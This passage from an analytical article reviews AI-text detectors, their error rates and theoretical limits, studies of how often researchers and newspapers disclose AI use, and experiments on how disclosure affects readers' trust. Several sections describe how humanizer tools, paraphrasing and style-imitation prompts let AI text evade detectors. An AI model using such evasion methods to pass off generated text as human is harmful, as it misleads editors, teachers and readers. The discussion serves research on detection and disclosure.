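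How the detector divides a text can explain this. Pangram splits long documents into segments and classifies each one in the context of the whole document. In the full essay, thousands of words that looked human surrounded the section on Coates. When the section was tested alone, it lacked that context, and the segment boundaries may have fallen in different places. Pangram's founder, commenting on deBoer's post, said that version 3.3 used segments of roughly 150–350 words and could label a 200-word segment as AI because of 50 AI-written words. The founder agreed this was confusing and said the company was working on changes.

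A detector's result for a passage can depend on how much of the surrounding text someone pastes in, so an accuser can try many excerpts until one is flagged. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 sections of 300 words. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 0.19 percent, the figure deBoer attributes to Pangram, checking each section separately gives an honest writer about a 3 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

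Scanning the whole document reduces this risk but can hide real AI use. DeBoer found that human text with an AI passage inserted could be rated 100 percent human, and that the reverse could be rated 100 percent AI. He also spent about 15 minutes writing a stilted 100-word paragraph against free school lunches, which Pangram rated as fully AI. Pangram's founder replied that any classifier can be fooled on purpose and that such cases should be kept separate from ordinary error rates. That is a reasonable statistical point, but some people may naturally write in the stilted style deBoer used.

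Flags on many parts of a document are much stronger evidence than a flag on one. The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026 rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, without full review because Pangram had flagged a large share of their text windows. Even under the strictest threshold, half of a paper's windows had to be flagged. Suppose an author only polishes a 20-window paper, and each window has a 3 percent chance of a false flag, as in the peer review test. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more windows are flagged is less than one in a billion. But errors on one author's windows may cluster, and Saha and colleagues warn against applying their rate to whole papers. The NeurIPS organizers also considered authors' declarations of AI use and patterns in their submissions.

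### Tools that disguise AI text

Companies sell tools, often called humanizers, that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Test results for these tools vary widely, even with products from the same company. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through one such tool, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96 percent of them. Pangram's average score on the recent abstracts fell to 0.03 or 0.04, so a somewhat lower cut-off would have helped little.

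Saha and colleagues tested a different version of Pangram on fully AI-generated peer reviews. It labeled 44.6 percent as AI and 48.2 percent as mixed, while GPTZero labeled 86.7 percent as AI. The two studies also used different kinds of text, and Pangram's settings may have differed, so a journal can't assume that either result applies to its own submissions.

Writers who have followed the rules can also make a false accusation more likely by disguising their text to avoid one. When Saha and colleagues ran AI-polished human reviews through the tool, the share that GPTZero labeled as AI rose about 20-fold, from 3.0 to 65.6 percent.

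Light rewriting may not help text evade detection. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested open detectors on ChatGPT answers that a small language model had rewritten. Light rewriting didn't make answers from any source harder to distinguish from human text, while heavy rewriting reduced the detection rate of the most affected detector from 99.5 to 67.5 percent. Writers don't necessarily need a special tool to evade detection. In Epoch AI's tests, simple requests to imitate an author's style led to miss rates of 10 to 18 percent.

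*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. It analyzes the output of 11 commercial tools on 33 AI-written texts from October 2026, using scores from seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average probability that a text was human ranged from 0.13 for the least effective tool to 0.96 for the most effective.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the tools preserved numbers, names and quotations. Depending on the tool, between 35 and 65 percent of the 20 texts with such details had at least one changed or dropped. Many of these changes were harmless, such as a reworded sample phrase in quotation marks. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11 to 58 percent. The rates for individual tools are rough because each is based on only 20 texts, but the risk to accuracy is clear. A disguised article may get past a detector and still contain a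 wrong figure that a fact-checker could catch.

Detector companies respond by training on disguised text. Pangram says that version 3.3 caught twice as many texts rewritten by commercial tools as its predecessor. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector* reports that Pangram 4, a model six times larger, also resists these tools. eesel AI repeats the company's claim that Pangram 4 catches 98.83 percent of AI text rewritten by 13 commercial tools.

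That figure is hard to reconcile with the result for the most effective tool in Wang and colleagues' comparison, whose output received an average human probability of 0.96 across seven detectors. Even if six detectors gave it a probability of 1, the seventh must have given it an average of at least about 0.7. Either Pangram 4 was not among the seven, or it did much worse on this tool than the company's overall figure suggests. Tools and detectors both change often, so a detection rate measured in July may be out of date by October.

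### A limit on every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on how reliable any possible detector can be, however well trained. The limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, measured by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in a set and the probability that a human text does. One such set is all texts that contain a certain phrase. TV is 0 if people and models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same texts.

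The texts that a detector flags are also a set. At any cut-off, therefore, the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Sadasivan and colleagues turn this into a limit on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The limit is

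AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even then, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent could catch at most 51 percent of AI texts, and one that caught 90 percent would have to flag at least 40 percent of human texts. More training could not remove this trade-off for the same two groups of texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance between human and AI text to shrink as models improved, and noted that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of writers. Ordinary AI text is still easy to distinguish. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram detected 97 percent of AI texts with no false positives, which implies a distance of roughly 0.97 or more for texts like those. The limit on detection matters more for disguised or imitative text, where the distance may be much smaller. But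 a detector's failure doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better detector might succeed.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but reply that a tester can often collect more text. Suppose a detector flags 55 percent of an AI system's posts and 45 percent of a person's. The tester can learn almost nothing from one post. Of 400 independent posts from one account, however, the detector would flag about 220 if an AI wrote them and about 180 if a person did. Classifying accounts with more than 200 flagged posts as AI would misjudge about 2 percent of accounts of either kind.

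Chakraborty and colleagues show that the TV between whole collections approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, provided that human and AI writing differ at all. The number needed for a given AUROC is at least of the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

For a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives about 230 samples, though it leaves out a constant factor. Halving the TV quadruples that number. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing made detection harder, but longer texts still helped.

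The two results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues limit what a detector can learn from one text of a given kind, while Chakraborty and colleagues let the amount of text grow. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also links the possibility of detection to the number of samples. A platform investigating a suspected bot may have thousands of posts, but a teacher may have one 500-word essay. The essay's sentences provide some extra evidence, but less than as many independent samples would, because the sentences share a topic and a writer. Chakraborty and colleagues' result for dependent samples therefore requires more text.

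Their argument also assumes that all the samples come from the same source. If a student writes three paragraphs and a model writes the fourth, adding the student's paragraphs can make the model's harder to detect, much as AI text went undetected inside human text in deBoer's experiments. DeBoer argues that an accusation should rest on a large-scale investigation of a writer's work, and the mathematics supports this if the question is whether someone habitually publishes AI text. It helps much less when an editor needs to know whether AI wrote one paragraph in the work of someone who usually writes without it.

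## How many writers obey disclosure rules

An editor who cannot tell from a text whether a model wrote part of it can ask the author, and most leading journals now do. The answers are useful only if authors who used AI say so. In most collections researchers have studied, the share of papers that disclose AI use is far smaller than the share that appear to involve it, a difference called the disclosure gap. Some of the gap comes from authors who break the rules, some from rules that exempt certain uses, and some from the method used to estimate how many papers involve AI.

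### What journals ask authors to disclose

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that AI cannot be listed as an author and that researchers should clearly declare its use. The Committee on Publication Ethics took the same position, and large publishers including Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley updated their instructions to authors.

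He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find. When they collected the policies again in October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

The rules are much less clear about small language corrections. The STM Association's 2023 guidelines recommend no disclosure for these, and some publishers exempt "light editing". In an interview for Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, says he wants publishers to drop that exemption because light editing has no clear boundaries. An author whose chatbot has rephrased every second sentence could honestly believe that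 the exemption applies.

He and Bu's survey of journal policies shows a similar uncertainty. About 97 percent of the journals allow AI for writing and editing, but only 63 percent allow it for checking language and grammar. A journal that allows AI for writing is unlikely to forbid it for grammar, so the remaining policies probably don't mention grammar. Researchers submitting to those journals have to guess whether a grammar check needs a disclosure statement.

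### Statements in published papers

In a 2026 *PNAS* study, He and Bu compared AI use in journals with and without an AI policy. They applied Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method to the adjectives in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. This estimated the AI share of each group of papers, such as all those from one month, but not of any single paper.

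From 2023 the estimated AI share rose both in journals with an AI policy and in journals without one, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly. He and Bu got similar trends from two other word-based methods and from the detector ZeroGPT. Having a policy therefore doesn't seem to reduce AI use.

That result is weaker evidence of disobedience than it may appear, because nearly all the policies permit AI as long as authors disclose it. An author could comply and still use AI as much as before. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some journals counted as having one probably had none for part of the period.

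He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for disclosures of AI help with writing. Their program looked for the names of AI tools and for words such as "use" and "assist", and a language model then judged whether each passage disclosed such help. They found 76 disclosures, about one in a thousand papers.

The share of papers that disclosed AI use rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimated that in that quarter about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17 percent of papers showed such signs. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures were in journals with an AI policy, but about 70 percent of journals had one, so the policies may not have made authors more likely to disclose.

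The true number of disclosures is probably higher than 76. He and Bu report the statements they found in methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals want a separate statement just before the references. A few collect disclosures through the submission system or in a cover letter, and a search of the published paper will miss these unless the journal also prints them. He and Bu also counted only help with writing, so an author who disclosed using ChatGPT for analysis code would not appear in their total.

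Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, a much higher figure than one in a thousand. Both results can be right, because Abrishami's count includes uses other than writing and covers only one field. But the lower figure is a poor guide to how willing researchers are to mention AI in general.

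Saad and Ting found that 0.81 percent of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed AI writing help. There was one disclosure for every 66 papers that showed traces of a language model. Their program searched for sentences that combined the name of an AI tool, a word about writing or editing, and a phrase such as "we used". It had to distinguish Google's Gemini from the Gemini telescopes, and Anthropic's Claude from colleagues named Claude.

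Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which the program had found no disclosure statement, and confirmed that none had one. They calculate that the program misses a statement in fewer than 2 percent of papers, but 2 percent is more than twice the disclosure rate they measured. If the program had missed statements in that many papers, about 2.8 percent would disclose AI use, or one for every 19 papers with traces of a model. That ratio would still be large, but less than a third of the reported one.

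Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing, but some may have left out a good deal. telescoper (2026), an editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, observes in the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that authors who declare AI use tend to understate its extent. A count of disclosure statements treats such a paper as a success for the rule, even though it may have misled its readers.

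### Answers on submission forms

Some publishers ask every author who submits a manuscript whether they used AI. BMJ Group, which publishes the *British Medical Journal*, made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 manuscripts that its journals received between then and November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7 percent). Of those who did, 87 percent had used it to improve their writing.

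Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has asked authors whether they used AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7 percent). The rate rose from 1.6 percent in September 2023 to 4.2 percent in May 2025. Half of the authors who declared AI use gave language and editing as a reason, and 8 percent said AI had helped to generate or draft content.

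JAMA's disclosure rate in May 2025 was about ten times the rate that He and Bu found in published papers from early that year. The journals and fields differ, but the form probably matters too. An author who wants to hide AI use can leave a sentence out of a paper, but has to give a false answer to a required question. The journal also has that answer on file if the matter comes up later.

Even when asked directly, many authors who used AI probably did not say so. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers reported using AI in their work. These surveys are a poor measure of undisclosed use, because a researcher who uses AI every week may not have used it on a particular manuscript. Comparing disclosures with signs of AI use in the same manuscripts is a better method.

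In early 2025, a detector used by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) flagged 36 percent of 7,177 abstracts, but authors disclosed AI use in only 9 percent of submissions. At least three in four flagged abstracts therefore came from manuscripts with no disclosure. The share is higher if some authors disclosed AI use that the detector did not find in their abstracts.

False positives can account for very little of this. The AACR's detector had flagged 0.22 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 16 of the 7,177, but it flagged nearly 2,600. More plausibly, the authors may have thought their use of AI was too minor to report. Evanko and Di Natale, who studied the AACR's earlier submissions, could not tell whether AI had drafted, translated or merely edited a flagged text.

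### A ban on AI in peer review

In late 2023, the AACR's journals also tried a stricter rule by banning reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale found that the number of reviews flagged as AI fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year. They describe this as a drop of more than 50 percent, but it is a drop of 26 percent. The share of reviews flagged could have halved only if the total number of reviews had risen by about half.

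With counts this small, the ban may have had no effect. Even if the number of reviews and the rate of AI use had both stayed the same, a difference of 12 or more would occur by chance about one time in five. The number of flags then began rising again. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 sets of reviewer comments (4.8 percent), an average of 87 per quarter, nearly twice the number in the quarter before the drop.

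A ban on AI use also removes any reason to disclose it. No more than 0.9 percent of reviewers at any JAMA Network journal reported using AI, and Perlis and colleagues suggest that guidance against such use may be one reason. To disclose, a reviewer who had pasted a confidential manuscript into a chatbot would have to admit breaking the rules. An editor at a journal with a ban therefore learns almost nothing when a reviewer doesn't report AI use.

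### The rapid change in mathematics

Disclosure in mathematics has recently become far more common than in these medical and astronomical papers. Abrishami (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, 2026) reports that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. De Bie read 152 preprints in September and found an AI statement in 67 of them (44 percent). Six of these said that the authors had used no AI, so 61 papers (40 percent) disclosed some use.

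These figures don't form a precise trend, because De Bie covered only classical analysis and representation theory and read every paper by hand, which probably catches more disclosure statements than an automated search. But the two fields had almost the same disclosure rate, and the rise from 4 to 25 percent in four months is large and comes from a single analysis, so it can't be dismissed as a difference in method.

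The disclosure rate may have risen because mathematicians are using AI more, rather than because they have become more honest about it. Models became much better at research mathematics during 2026. If 8 percent of papers involved AI in April and 50 percent did in August, half of the authors who used AI would have disclosed it in each month, even though the share of papers with a disclosure rose sixfold.

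Measuring how many mathematicians obey disclosure rules would require an independent estimate of AI use, which a text detector can't provide. A model may supply the key lemma of a paper that a mathematician then writes up without help, leaving no trace of AI in the prose. The share of mathematics papers that disclose AI use could therefore even exceed the share that a detector flags. De Bie thinks that disclosure statements still understate actual use, but nobody knows by how much.

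Differences in how researchers used AI may explain much of the contrast between mathematics and medicine. In De Bie's sample, 53 of the 61 papers that disclosed AI had used it for the mathematics itself. The other eight, 5.3 percent of all papers in the sample, reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures. At BMJ Group, authors disclosed AI help with their writing in 5.0 percent of all submissions. Mathematicians seem to report purely linguistic help about as rarely as medical researchers do, and their high overall rate comes from papers that used AI for the mathematics. The comparison rests on only eight papers, and authors who disclosed mathematical help may also have used AI for language without saying so, but the similar rates suggest that mathematicians are not unusually open about every use.

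Credit may explain this difference. Mathematicians already acknowledge colleagues who suggest a proof, but few would acknowledge a friend for correcting their grammar. An author who doesn't disclose that a model proved a lemma is also taking credit for the idea. According to The Aperiodical, the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI by mathematicians, asks researchers to disclose AI use in full, take responsibility for AI-generated content published in their names, and make sure credit goes where it is due.

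Peer pressure has probably helped too. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, so an author who discloses AI use follows a norm backed by the profession's main international body. De Bie applied more personal pressure by writing to all 152 papers' authors. By the time De Bie published the results, 33 had replied, and several promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. An arXiv editor also promised to look further into the matter.

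Stigma remains, but Washington University in St. Louis notes that many of the papers with an AI statement come from well-established authors. Those authors have less to lose, and their example may make disclosure easier for others. Some of De Bie's correspondents still refused to name the model they had used, so a referee would know that AI was involved but not which model's typical mistakes to look for.

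The kind of use has the most direct support of these explanations, because the statements themselves describe it. Peer pressure could better explain why the change came so quickly, but it coincided with the rapid improvement in the models, and nobody has separated their effects. A journal could test the effect of peer pressure by sending De Bie's email to a random half of its authors and comparing how many in each half add a statement.

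### Disclosure in American newspapers

Newspapers have no common disclosure rule like the ICMJE's, so each one decides what to tell its readers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram classified about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers and in some subjects, such as weather.

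Russell and colleagues then read 100 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure in only five. This measures disclosure more directly than most studies of scientific writing do, because it checks the same articles that appear to involve AI. With a sample of 100, the true disclosure rate could be from about 2 to 11 percent.

False positives would not change the result much. Even at a false positive rate of 1 percent, far higher than most tests of Pangram have found, only about one flagged article in ten would be human-written. At least 85 of the 100 would then probably still be AI-written and undisclosed. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the study, founded Pangram, so an independent repeat with another detector would be useful.

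It is harder to say who failed to disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues also examined about 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and found them 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as the same papers' news articles. Outside contributors write many opinion pieces, and editors may not know whether they used AI, so a newspaper that never asks them cannot tell its readers.

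### How the choice of detector changes the gap

Measuring a disclosure gap means comparing the share of texts that appear to involve AI with the share whose writers say so. Counts of disclosures can be wrong, as the searches for statements in published papers show, but estimates of AI use usually vary much more. Holzwarth and colleagues report that earlier studies of word frequencies put AI use in 2024 at 12 to 16 percent of research papers. Their own method gives 31 percent for biomedical abstracts and 52 percent for full papers in the same year.

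The earlier studies took the share of papers containing a marker word and subtracted the share expected without AI. This always underestimates AI use, because some writers who used AI would have written the marker word anyway, and others used none of the words studied. Holzwarth and colleagues' formula and pooled word list avoid most of this underestimate.

The table shows how the gap between disclosure and use changes with the estimate of AI use. It compares BMJ Group's disclosure rate with three estimates for research papers published in 2024.

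| Texts | Share disclosing AI | How AI use was estimated | Apparent AI share | Disclosure gap | Papers with apparent AI per disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | Earlier word-frequency studies | 12–16% | 6–10 points | 2–3 |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | Holzwarth and colleagues, abstracts | 31% | 25 points | 5 |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | Holzwarth and colleagues, full papers | 52% | 46 points | 9 |
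| AACR submissions, early 2025 | 9% | Detector, abstracts | 36% | 27 points | 4 |
| Highly ranked journals, early 2025 | 0.43% | He and Bu, word frequencies | About 17% | About 17 points | 40 |
| Astronomy papers, 2025 | 0.81% | Saad and Ting, lowest estimate | 36% | 35 points | 44 |
| Astronomy papers, 2025 | 0.81% | Saad and Ting, headline estimate | 54% | 53 points | 66 |

BMJ Group's authors disclosed nearly half or about a ninth of their AI use, depending on the estimate. None of the three estimates comes from BMJ's own submissions, and the AI share varies widely by country. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated it at 28 percent for papers from the United Kingdom and 85 percent for those from South Korea. More than half of BMJ's submissions came from Asia, so the average for all biomedical papers may be too low for its journals.

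Detection results also depend on which part of a paper is scanned. In the AACR's manuscripts from 2024, the detector flagged 23 percent of abstracts but 10 percent of methods sections. unslop (2026), the maker of another detector, has seen the same paper score under 20 percent on its abstract and over 70 percent on its body. A publisher that scans only abstracts could therefore miss authors who had a model write the discussion, and underestimate its disclosure gap.

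The gap between estimated and disclosed AI use can also appear to shrink when writers learn to hide the signs of AI. Saad and Ting found that the excess of marker words in AI-assisted astronomy papers fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026, as authors adapted to the words that revealed AI use. A method that assumes a constant excess would mistake part of this drop for a fall in AI use, so the gap would seem to narrow even if the number of disclosures stayed the same.

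Saad and Ting allow for the change by measuring the vocabulary of papers that disclose AI use, quarter by quarter. But this makes their estimate depend on the few authors who disclose. If authors who don't disclose also take more care to remove the telltale words, their papers will look less like the disclosed ones, and the method may count some of these undisclosed papers as unassisted.

Even a perfect measure of AI use would not show how many authors break the rules, because some uses are exempt. Suppose 500 of a journal's 1,000 papers involve AI, but in 400 of them the authors only corrected their grammar, which the journal does not require them to report. If 60 of the other 100 papers carry a statement and none of the 400 do, then 50 percent of papers involve AI and 6 percent disclose it. The disclosure gap is 44 percentage points, yet 60 percent of the authors whom the rule covers have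 obeyed it. If the journal exempted nothing, the same papers and statements would give a compliance rate of 12 percent.

This distinction affects how harshly to judge authors who don't disclose AI use. He and Bu describe these authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach", while Glynn compares nondisclosure to concealing a conflict of interest and calls it a lie. Glynn's description fits an author who has a model draft the discussion section and then answers "no" on a disclosure form. It is unfair to an author who used a model to correct some grammar under a rule that doesn't mention grammar, but a detector may flag both papers.

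## Why writers stay silent and what disclosure does to readers' trust

Some writers who don't disclose their use of AI may fear that readers will hold it against them. Others may misunderstand the rules or think the help was too minor to mention. Surveys show that many researchers find the rules confusing. The evidence that writers fear readers' judgment is mostly anecdotal, but experiments on readers suggest that this fear is often justified.

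### The reasons writers give

Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers across Europe in using AI, often asks them whether they tell journals when they use it. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that those who stay silent do so mainly because they fear the consequences. A manuscript has to get past an editor and several referees, and any one of them who dislikes AI could get it rejected. Many of these researchers are happy to use AI themselves but suspect colleagues who use it of cutting corners.

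Staiman is recalling conversations rather than reporting a survey, and people who attend AI training may use AI more than most. Staiman's manuscript-editing company provides better evidence of concealment. It has seen a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts that authors wrote or translated with AI, partly because the authors fear failing a detector test.

The mathematician's essay from Washington University in St. Louis describes a worry about credit. If an author says that AI helped carry out a proof, readers may assume it also supplied the ideas. Nobody rewards the author for being candid, so the sensible choice is to say nothing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that He and Bu suggest a similar fear to explain the low disclosure rate they found in journals. But they did not ask authors why they had stayed silent.

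The evidence that the rules are unclear is firmer. The Oxford University Press survey found widespread confusion about when to disclose, and other surveys suggest that researchers disagree about which uses matter. In one that Mirończuk cites, more than 60 percent of respondents rejected having AI write an initial peer review, but 57 percent accepted using it to help a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript. *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (2025) found that digital humanists agreed that disclosure was important but not on how to do it.

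Even people who study these rules describe them differently. Staiman says the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) asks authors to submit all AI chats related to their research. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a tool for writing disclosures, says the ACM requires full disclosure and recommends a statement in the acknowledgments. The policy may have changed between the two accounts, but an author who read both would not know whether a statement is enough or whether they must also submit their chats.

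Some authors don't think their use of AI is worth reporting. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he reports nothing if AI only speeds up a task he could have done himself. By that test, a fluent writer wouldn't have to disclose that a model rewrote a whole discussion section, but a colleague with weaker English would. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that authors also play down their use by comparing themselves with someone who accepts everything ChatGPT suggests, instead of with someone who writes unaided. Others may not realize they are using AI, since software companies now build it into search engines and word processors.

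An author can also satisfy a rule while revealing very little. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examined 80 articles from journals with disclosure policies and found AI statements in 14. Eight of these were vague acknowledgments, and only one documented the use well enough for a reader to trace part of it. The sample is small and was chosen partly for topics, methods or styles that suggested AI use, so it is weak evidence of how common such statements are elsewhere.

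### What happens to trust in the person who discloses

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in every experiment. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted companies 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it.

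Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. But it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. Ober gives no figure for this extra loss, so it is unclear how much more a writer risks by staying silent.

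*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* describes a smaller follow-up by Schilke and Reimann. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from its managing director dismissing a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it.

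The gap is 0.46 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had not seen the disclosure would be more trusting about 63 percent of the time. With only 94 participants, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice this estimate. People also particularly expect personal attention in a dismissal letter, so the result may not carry over to a methods section.

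Schilke and Reimann think disclosure first makes the work seem unusual, which leads people to question the writer's commitment and sincerity. Their data fit this explanation. If it is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes routine, because a disclosure would no longer stand out. The researchers say in an essay from the University of Arizona that it is still unclear whether this will happen.

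### Experiments with stories, news and abstracts

Readers of a story or an article may care more about the text than about its writer. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) tested this by telling people that human-written texts came from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. Participants felt more negative about the creator when they thought AI was involved, but they did not judge the content differently.

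Larger experiments on creative writing did find that disclosure lowered readers' ratings of the text. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated writing samples from ChatGPT 6.2 percent lower on average when they knew AI was involved. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop in ratings.

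Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. Their 254 participants read a story of about 200 words labeled as human-written, AI-written or neither. The label made little difference to ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, although readers thought that the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. With about 85 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 6 percent, so it doesn't contradict the larger study.

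*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that disclosure lowered quality ratings for essays and stories, especially when AI had generated new content. A writer who used AI only for editing may lose less by saying so, at least if readers don't assume that AI did more.

Several experiments have found that AI labels on news reduce trust or perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed the drop in perceived accuracy in a random sample of British adults, but found few broader effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans and found that an AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Readers may therefore trust a labeled text less and still be persuaded by it.

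More detailed disclosure doesn't necessarily help a newspaper. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures made readers check sources more often but reduced their trust and subscriptions, though they said they preferred the detail. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* likewise found that learning about AI use affected people more than any reassurance about human checks. Listing an article's sources is more promising, and it reduced the loss of trust in a study that *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes.

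Scientific abstracts are the clearest case in which disclosing AI use did not lower readers' trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts of papers from before ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one that a Llama model had rewritten, and one that the model had generated from the full paper. Some readers knew which version they were reading, and the rest had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

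| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust even in fully generated abstracts, but the increase was only 0.03 points. The gains were much larger for human-written and AI-edited abstracts. When readers compared all three versions knowing their origins, they strongly preferred the AI-edited one. The study had few readers, so these estimates are rough, but they show no sign that disclosing AI editing makes experts who use AI themselves think less of an abstract.

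The readers who had to guess may explain why. They identified the right version only 36 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and suspected AI involvement about equally in all three versions. An author who says nothing to such readers doesn't get the full trust they would give to a text they believed a human wrote. Disclosure therefore loses much less trust when readers already suspect AI than when they would otherwise assume a human wrote the text.

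*Label Over Logic?* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants gave an average trust rating of 2.93 to online commenters labeled "AI" and 2.83 to those with no label, a difference small enough to be chance. Commenters labeled "Human+AI" averaged 3.39, and those labeled "Human" averaged 3.69. Disclosing AI involvement therefore earned more trust than having no label, as long as the label also said that a human had taken part.

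Suspicion of AI use can hurt human work too. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article with either a real photograph or an AI image. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. People who distrust the media may be quicker to suspect AI, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference.

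### When only some AI texts carry a label

A label can also change what readers think of the texts around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes a study in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A partly AI-written corpus is such a mixture, so writers who label their work honestly may lose the most trust there.

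When some texts are labeled as AI-written, readers may trust the unlabeled ones more. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". That group rated those six somewhat less accurate than the control group did, but rated the headlines without warnings more accurate, including the other six false ones. Some people apparently took a missing warning to mean that the headline had passed a check.

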